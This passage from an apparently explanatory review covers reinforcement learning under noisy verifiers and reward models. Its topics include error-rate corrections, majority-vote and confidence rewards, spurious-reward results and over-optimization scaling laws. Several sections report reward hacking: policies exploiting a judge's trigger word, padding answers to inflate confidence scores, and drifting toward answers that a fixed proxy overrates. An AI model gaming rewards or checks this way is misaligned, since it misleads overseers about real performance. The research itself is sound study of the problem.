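In a more realistic experiment, Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict whether each test would pass, without running the code. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the tests were actually run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but the small judge's passes were wrong more often. The experiment included only one run per judge, and each judge scored a different policy's answers, so it doesn't establish which of the small judge's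 errors caused the decline.

### When errors depend on the answer

The J condition assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, and that the error rates stay the same during training. Neither assumption holds for a judge that passes answers containing a certain phrase. The policy can learn to use the phrase, which lowers J.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier for decimal addition and subtraction. Random errors mostly delayed learning, in line with the theory. Rejecting correct answers that used a particular mathematical format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

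Passing every answer that contained a particular word was more harmful. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 85.6% with an error-free reward, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The policy trained with "Certainly" opened its answers with that word and mostly went on to reason correctly. The one trained with "python" wrote Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output, so learning to trigger the error also taught it a bad way of doing arithmetic.

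This can't be predicted from J at the start of training. If the verifier's only mistake were to accept bad answers containing "python", and one bad answer in a hundred contained it, J would begin at 0.99. Even removing some of a verifier's errors can make training worse. When the verifier accepted wrong numbers close to the correct one on either side, accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. When it accepted them on only one side, and so made strictly fewer errors, training could collapse. Presumably a policy can learn to aim for the side that the verifier accepts.

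Egashira and colleagues traced the outcome to how often the policy produces the trigger at the start and how much advantage the trigger brings. A trigger that worked only half the time did no lasting harm, because a correct answer earned more reward. Developers should therefore measure a judge's error rate both overall and separately for answers with particular features, such as stock phrases or unusual length.

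### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, a simple formula removes their effect on the average reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With the verifier from the first example, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.4) / 0.3 = 2 for a pass and −0.4 / 0.3 = −1.33 for a fail. A good answer passes 70% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.33 = 1. For a bad answer, the average is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages, although each corrected reward is still noisy.

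In GRPO, this correction has no effect when J is positive. It shifts and rescales every reward in the group equally, and the standardization cancels both changes, as it did for the harsher judge in the background section. If two of eight answers pass, the corrected rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.44. The passing answers get (2 + 0.5) / 1.44 = +1.73, the same as without the correction. This holds even if the error rates differ between questions, because each group contains answers to a single question. If J is negative, the correction reverses the signs, but the developer has to know that J is negative.

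El Mansouri and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is to use Dr. GRPO, the variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Random errors shrink its average update to J times the original size, and dividing by J restores it. The other is to divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors, instead of the observed one. In the example, the corrected rewards have a variance of 2.76, of which 2.60 comes from the verifier's errors. Subtracting this leaves 0.16, whose square root is 0.40, the standard deviation with a perfect verifier. Because errors account for nearly all of the variance, the variance estimate from a small group can be far off or even negative, so the method sets a minimum.

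To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues held out a fifth of their training questions and altered half of the correct answers. They then used one pair of rates for all the other questions. This simple method fails when a verifier's errors depend on the question.

When artificial noise made 20% of bad answers pass and 30% of good answers fail, Dr. GRPO and the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on school mathematics from 65.9% to 70.6%. Without noise, accuracy reached 74.3%. With the AceMath reward model as the verifier, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming, where the reward model was much less reliable, the gains were 1.5 points for the Qwen model and 0.1 for the Llama model.

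When one pair of error rates applies to every question, the Dr. GRPO correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This produces the same gradient as raising the learning rate by that factor and weakening the KL penalty to match, so these gains don't come from better information about which answers are right. Consistent with this explanation, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0% under light artificial noise, compared with 65.7% with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularization.

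The results for ordinary GRPO show how much chance may matter. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the simple correction and 79.1% with the adjusted standard deviation. The simple correction should leave GRPO's updates unchanged, so the 3.7-point drop must come from chance or implementation details, and it is larger than the 2.7-point gain from the full method.

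*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with an unbiased one, as in the formula above. The forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the policy update and needs only the false negative rate. If the verifier rejects 30% of good answers, passing answers could get a weight of +0.3 and failing ones −0.7. A good answer has an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, whatever the false positive rate, while a bad one has an average weight of −J. The policy therefore moves away from bad answers whenever J is positive.

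Both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and Cai and colleagues found that learning was faster with the forward correction and stayed stable under heavier noise. Egashira and colleagues see less value in the correction, describing it as "effectively a change in learning rate".

Cai and colleagues also found a practical way to measure false negatives during training. A rule-based checker may reject a correct answer, such as 12/36 when the answer key gives 1/3. They have a small language model recheck the rejected answers and use the share it overturns to estimate the false negative rate, so the estimate can be updated as the policy changes.

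### A vision judge for computer-use agents

Corrections are most attractive for tasks where only a fallible judge can supply the reward. A person can often see on the screen whether an agent has completed a computer task, such as changing a setting, but it is hard to write a program that checks this. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) used Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that interprets images, as the judge. The model took the instruction and the final screenshot as input and output whether the task was complete.

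The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to estimate the judge's error rates on each system. They then used PPO to train an existing agent, UI-TARS, with either the raw or the corrected reward. PPO doesn't standardize rewards within groups, which would cancel the correction. They trained some models on all three systems together and others on one system each. The table shows the share of tasks completed on a separate benchmark for each system.

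| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw reward, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected reward, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw reward, one model per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward, one model per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The raw reward improved the agent in every case, so the judge was accurate enough even without correction. The evidence that the correction helps is weaker. For a model trained on a single system, the correction applies the same shift and scale to every reward and adds no information about which attempts succeeded. For a model trained on all three systems, it can also compensate for differences in the judge's errors between systems, so it should help more. But it added only 1.4 to 2.0 points for that model, compared with 1.4 to 8.5 points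 for the models trained on a single system. Some of these differences may be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and others may come from the changed size of the reward.

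## What the model must already be able to do

An update can reinforce only answers that the policy has sampled, so a policy that always fails at a task learns nothing from that task, even with a perfect verifier.

### Answers the policy never gives

For a perfect verifier, the formula from *Rate or Fate?* for the change in the share of bad answers, p, simplifies to

dp/dt = −η × [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

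If the policy never gives a good answer, p is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so p stays at 1 however long training lasts. If good answers are rare, they spread slowly. Solving the equation shows that a policy starting with 0.1% good answers takes about 12 times as long to reach 50% as one starting with 10%.

Groups are small in practice, which slows learning further. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts fails 16 times in a row with probability 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%, so about one in 63 groups of 16 contains a success. The others provide no training signal. The table shows the share of groups with at least one success.

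| Success rate | 16 answers | 64 answers | 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.5% |

Verifier errors also do more harm when successes are rare. Suppose a verifier passes every good answer and 1% of bad ones. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a bad answer that passed, roughly nine times the share that contain a good one. The average update is still in the right direction, because J is 0.99, but training needs many groups for that average to outweigh the noise.

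A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the practical limit is how many samples it needs to produce a good answer. That number can fall during training, because all prompts share the same parameters and practice on one problem may raise the success rate on another.

Researchers disagree about how far training extends the range of problems a model can solve. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that training raised pass@k when k was small but reduced the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts. *Rate or Fate?* offers a partial explanation. In its theoretical model, the good answer that is most likely at the start eventually crowds out the other good ones. By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive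 to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that a mathematics model trained on correct labels had a higher pass@k than the starting model at every k reported.

### Bringing good answers within reach

Demonstrations can overcome this barrier because supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of text that the policy would never have sampled. They helped in Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason. Demonstrations only have to make the policy succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. If imitation raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the share of groups of 16 samples with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 56%.

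A developer can also start with easier tasks. A policy that almost never solves a hard problem may solve a simpler version one time in five, in which case 97% of groups contain at least one success. Some systems generate such tasks automatically. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero, in which one model writes problems for another and gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident.

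The simplest remedy is to sample more answers, but the table shows how quickly the required compute grows. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, going from 16 to 256 answers takes 16 times as much sampling and still leaves 77% of groups without a success. Some methods discard groups in which all rewards are equal, which saves the compute for updating on them but not for sampling them. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the policy's choices more random, can produce more varied answers with no extra compute, though many of them will be worse.

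### Majority vote as a reward

If a policy already gets many answers right, its own answers can supply a reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded the answers that matched it. It trained on each benchmark's questions without using the answer key. The table shows accuracy before and after training on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and on MATH-500, a broader set of problems.

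| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

The correct answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers to a question are correct, 30% share one tempting mistake, and the rest are scattered. A vote among 64 answers is then right about 83% of the time, and a vote among 512 is right more than 99% of the time. If instead 40% share the mistake and 30% are correct, the mistake wins at those same rates, so a larger vote is more likely to be wrong.

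*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error. Its method makes smaller updates on questions where a different sample of answers could easily have changed the vote, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings. The method does not address questions where the policy's most common answer is wrong, because that error is generally impossible to detect without outside information.

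Zuo and colleagues attribute their success on hard questions to "lucky hits". On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Most answers were wrong in different ways, so even when the vote picked a wrong answer, they didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

That 92% makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose 6 of 64 answers are correct, 11 share the same mistake, and 47 are scattered. The vote picks the mistake, but 73% of the rewards are still right because the 47 scattered answers correctly get 0. However, the 6 correct answers also get 0 and the 11 that share the mistake get 1, so J is negative and the update makes the correct answer less likely. The lucky hits limit the damage on such questions but don't teach the policy anything useful about them. The gains must come from questions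 where the vote is right, and from what the policy learns on those questions that carries over to others.

This carryover can be substantial. In one run on AMC, another mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. The votes it trained on improved as the model improved.

The size of the gain depended on what the model already knew. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same small model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest, from similar starting levels of 26% and 22%. On the easiest problems, its average answer also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Some of the gain may therefore have come from finishing answers within the limit rather than from better mathematics.

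### Confidence as a reward

Voting needs short final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for a story. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead reward the policy's confidence in the text it writes. For each token, they measure how far the policy's predictions are from giving every token in its vocabulary V the same probability:

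self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π)

where U gives each token a probability of 1/|V|. With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The calculation never uses the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with this reward, with majority votes, and with the correct answers.

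| Reward | MATH-500 | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correctness in mathematics, and better in programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on school mathematics rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot, so much of its improvement came from learning to give a coherent answer.

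Confidence helps only if the policy tends to be more confident when it is right, and training can weaken that link. Zhao and colleagues found no reward hacking when the current policy supplied the confidence scores. When the frozen starting model scored the answers instead, the policy learned within about 100 updates to add an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Later work found problems even with the current policy's scores. In an example from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), average self-certainty rose from 93.7 at the best checkpoint to 101.6 at the last, where the policy checked its work repeatedly and still got the answer wrong.

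### Where self-generated rewards stop working

He et al. show why such rewards eventually fail. With a majority-vote reward and a KL penalty of strength β, one round of training run to completion would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β = 1, an answer with 40% probability would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% in successive rounds. Actual updates take smaller steps in the same direction. As long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, the policy ends up giving only that answer, whether or not it is correct.

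Experiments on single problems fit this account. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Training changed the correctness of the model's preferred answer on only three problems. On the other 22, it strengthened the model's existing preference.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. He et al. tuned five self-generated rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the policies failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy, which means the policy typically assigns high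 probability to one next token, produced repetition.

Performance stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. He et al. suggest that a policy can memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior much. In one experiment, almost all of the 32 initial majority answers were wrong, yet scores on other problems still improved. This again suggests that part of the benefit has little to do with the labels.

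A model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse on many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem during majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6% that the models could initially solve. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%, because its majority answer was already right on most problems when training began.

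The harm happens early. Llama's samples on MATH-500 contained the correct answer 41.1% of the time while the winning answer still changed from step to step, but only 3.3% of the time once the vote settled. Lin and colleagues use the rate at which winners change as a warning sign. They reduce the reward while the vote is unstable, give a small reward to strong minority answers, and skip many updates on contested problems once one answer dominates. These changes raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method can delay a false consensus, but it cannot identify which answer is right.

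The time to collapse also indicates how much a model already knows. Among the seven models He and colleagues tested, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where less than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones, and measuring that requires a key.

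### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
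| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

These results did not carry over to other model families. The accuracy of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. Even for Qwen, every reward except the one based on correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model's training data.

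Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training on any of the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama models by more than 20 points.

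Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though their advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the answer was sampled, and ignores updates that would push this ratio further outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.9, its ratio can never exceed 1.11, so clipping never blocks increases, but it does block further decreases once the ratio falls below 0.8. If a token had a probability of 0.1, clipping also blocks further increases once the ratio passes 1.2. On balance, clipping therefore reinforces what the policy already tends to write. When the researchers removed it, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

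Others suspect that the model had memorized the benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that uninformative rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) agrees that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but found that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. It also offers a model of how random rewards could help without memorization. The explanations are compatible, because clipping could strengthen both a useful habit and a memorized answer.

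The starting scores are another source of doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that adding meaningless placeholder text can raise its score considerably.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect as a measuring tool, applying random rewards to one model at different stages of pretraining. Early versions barely improved under any reward. Later versions improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. In mid-training, some runs reached high accuracy with random rewards as well. A model thus seems to need some relevant knowledge before correct rewards can help it, and considerably more before almost any reward can.

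### How wrong were the wrong labels?

Zhu and Kang checked the "incorrect" labels from *Spurious Rewards* and found that many were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker failed to recognize an equivalent answer. In a first sample of 20 labels, 8 were correct. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection to find correct labels, and removed 16.4% of the data. That left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

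Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% on AIME and 8.5% on AMC when trained on the cleaned set than when trained on correct labels. It did no better than when rewarded only for putting the answer in a box. On pass@k, the trained model beat the original only at k = 1 and fell up to 6.1% behind with more attempts, so training had reduced the range of problems it could solve.

The wrong labels were easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct labels, and its entropy fell faster. A majority vote entrenches a false consensus through the same process.

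The two papers conflict less than Zhu and Kang suggest when they say that their results invalidate the earlier findings. The cleaned data undermine Shao and colleagues' claim that wrong labels came within 5 points of correct ones, but they don't contradict the observation that wrong labels can raise Qwen's score. Shao and colleagues had suggested that wrong labels might work like a reward for format, which is roughly what Zhu and Kang found.

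Zhu and Kang's "random annotations" gave each problem a fixed random number as its answer, so the policy could earn a reward only by arriving at that number. Accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the starting model. They did not test coin-flip rewards, so the gains from random rewards on Qwen remain a separate result. Shao and colleagues now state in their revised abstract that such gains don't reflect a genuine improvement in capability. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and comparing them with an uninformative reward. If a method doesn't beat that control, the results don't show that its signal taught the model anything.

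The strongest evidence that label quality matters comes from Zhu and Kang's second experiment, which used real human errors. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them, or 62%, were wrong. After correcting these, they trained five models on both versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original labels.

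Methods for coping with noise didn't make up for the wrong labels. With half of the mathematics labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, for which they supplied the true error rates. None improved accuracy by more than 2% on all benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. On the database task, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1% to 16.3% below those trained on correct labels. The correction assumes that errors are random, but a wrong label stays wrong every time its question comes up.

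### Strong models trained on weaker labels

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knew. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. This was supervised learning, but it addressed the same problem of a capable student with an unreliable teacher. They measured the result as

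performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

where the strong ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students consistently outperformed their teachers but fell short of the ceiling. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, helped considerably on language tasks. With this term, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task closest to training a reward model.

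A student can outperform its teacher when it already represents the task well and the teacher's mistakes have no pattern that it can learn. Reinforcement learning has since given similar results. Policies trained on their own majority votes surpassed those votes, and Qwen3 8B improved for a time under a judge half its size. In the database experiment, however, the annotators' mistakes misled even models with 32 to 685 billion parameters.

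## Why improvement stops and reverses under a fixed signal

When Plesner and colleagues trained a policy with a small judge, the policy's true score peaked early and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. In training on a fixed proxy, true reward typically rises with the proxy at first, then levels off and falls. The policy's answers change during training, while the judge scoring them stays the same.

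### How the false positive rate climbs

Suppose that at the start of training, 20% of a policy's answers are good, 78% are plainly bad, and 2% are wrong but convincing. The judge passes 80% of the good answers, 20% of the plainly bad ones and 90% of the convincing ones. Its false positive rate is 22% and its J is 0.58, so it looks like a usable signal.

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy's probability for each kind of answer is the starting probability times e^(pass rate/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point, so each row of the table represents stronger optimization than the one above it.

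| 1/β | Good | Plainly bad | Convincing but wrong | Answers passed | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 33% | 22% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 74% | 14% | 12% | 73% | 52% | 0.28 |
| 7.8 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 80% | 80% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 82% | 88% | −0.08 |
| 20 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 84% | 90% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 88% | 90% | −0.10 |

Early training improves the policy, mostly by removing plainly bad answers. But the bad answers that remain are increasingly the ones the judge overrates, so its false positive rate rises. The share of good answers grows only while they pass more often than the average answer, that is, while J is positive, so it peaks when J reaches zero. By the last row, the policy gives fewer good answers than it did before training, although the judge passes 88% of its answers instead of 33%.

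The reversal requires bad answers that score higher than good ones. If the judge passed only 70% of the convincing bad answers, good answers would eventually replace them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar case, in which models were trained on programming tasks with test suites that passed some faulty programs. J stayed above zero, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common in any of the three model families and became slightly rarer in one. The average did not show that close to half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of the tasks.

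### The curves of 2022

Measuring over-optimization takes many true scores, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

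They optimized with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but the KL divergence between its answers and the policy's ordinary answers is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting value:

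best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly further optimization undoes it. This β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve:

best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / 2β and R = α² / 4β

reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and R = βd

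The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve at e, or 2.72, times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these fitted or extrapolated worse.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

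Larger proxy reward models were harder to over-optimize. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β fell as size increased. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so a single value fitted all the proxies and only β fell. Even a small drop in β matters for reinforcement learning. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

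Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, though the coefficients did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not over-optimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training.

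The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

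### How far the data allow a policy to move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the formula that was missing in 2022, the one for the amount of data. In their theoretical model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most

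σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further brings no benefit, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget from 2.6 to 8.7 and the maximum gain by 84%. That is a modest return on 500 times as much data.

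To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

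The formula gives a ceiling but does not predict a fall. The proof that the ceiling is reachable uses a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Because this proxy is right on average, optimizing it cannot lower the average true reward. Trained reward models lack this property. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers that the researchers had already sampled, so the law still needs to be tested on a policy that changes during training.

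According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that drop the reward model, such as direct preference optimization, deteriorate in a similar way at high KL divergence.

### When a KL penalty protects

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy then have a true reward 1 point above average, on average, and those that score 4 points above have a true reward 2 points above. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, so the true reward rises only half as much as the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the fall they observed, and they mainly suspect answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example,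 a reward model may have been trained only on cases where longer answers were better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied which kinds of error a KL penalty can control. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They split the proxy reward into true reward plus error and found that whether the penalty can control the error depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

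An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If that chance is 1/t², answers with an error above 1,000 make up one in a million of the starting policy's answers. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Answers with an error above a million make up only one in a trillion, but the policy needs to give them just once in 100,000 times to gain the same 10 points, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy barely changes and its ordinary answers get no better.

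A light-tailed error removes this loophole. If the chance that the error exceeds t is e^(−t), gaining the same 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit when the true reward is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

They then examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found reward distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards and found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35. A reward with fixed limits, such as a pass-fail check or a rubric score between 0 and 1, cannot have heavy tails.

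However, Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption. The judge in the first example never gives more than 1 point, so its errors are light-tailed, but they are concentrated on convincing wrong answers. A KL penalty then helps only if it is strong enough. With the β of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, 45% of the example policy's final answers would be good, compared with 80% at the best setting. *Rate or Fate?* recommends KL penalties for stability but warns that they cannot make a misleading verifier useful.

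### Proxies that fit only the starting policy

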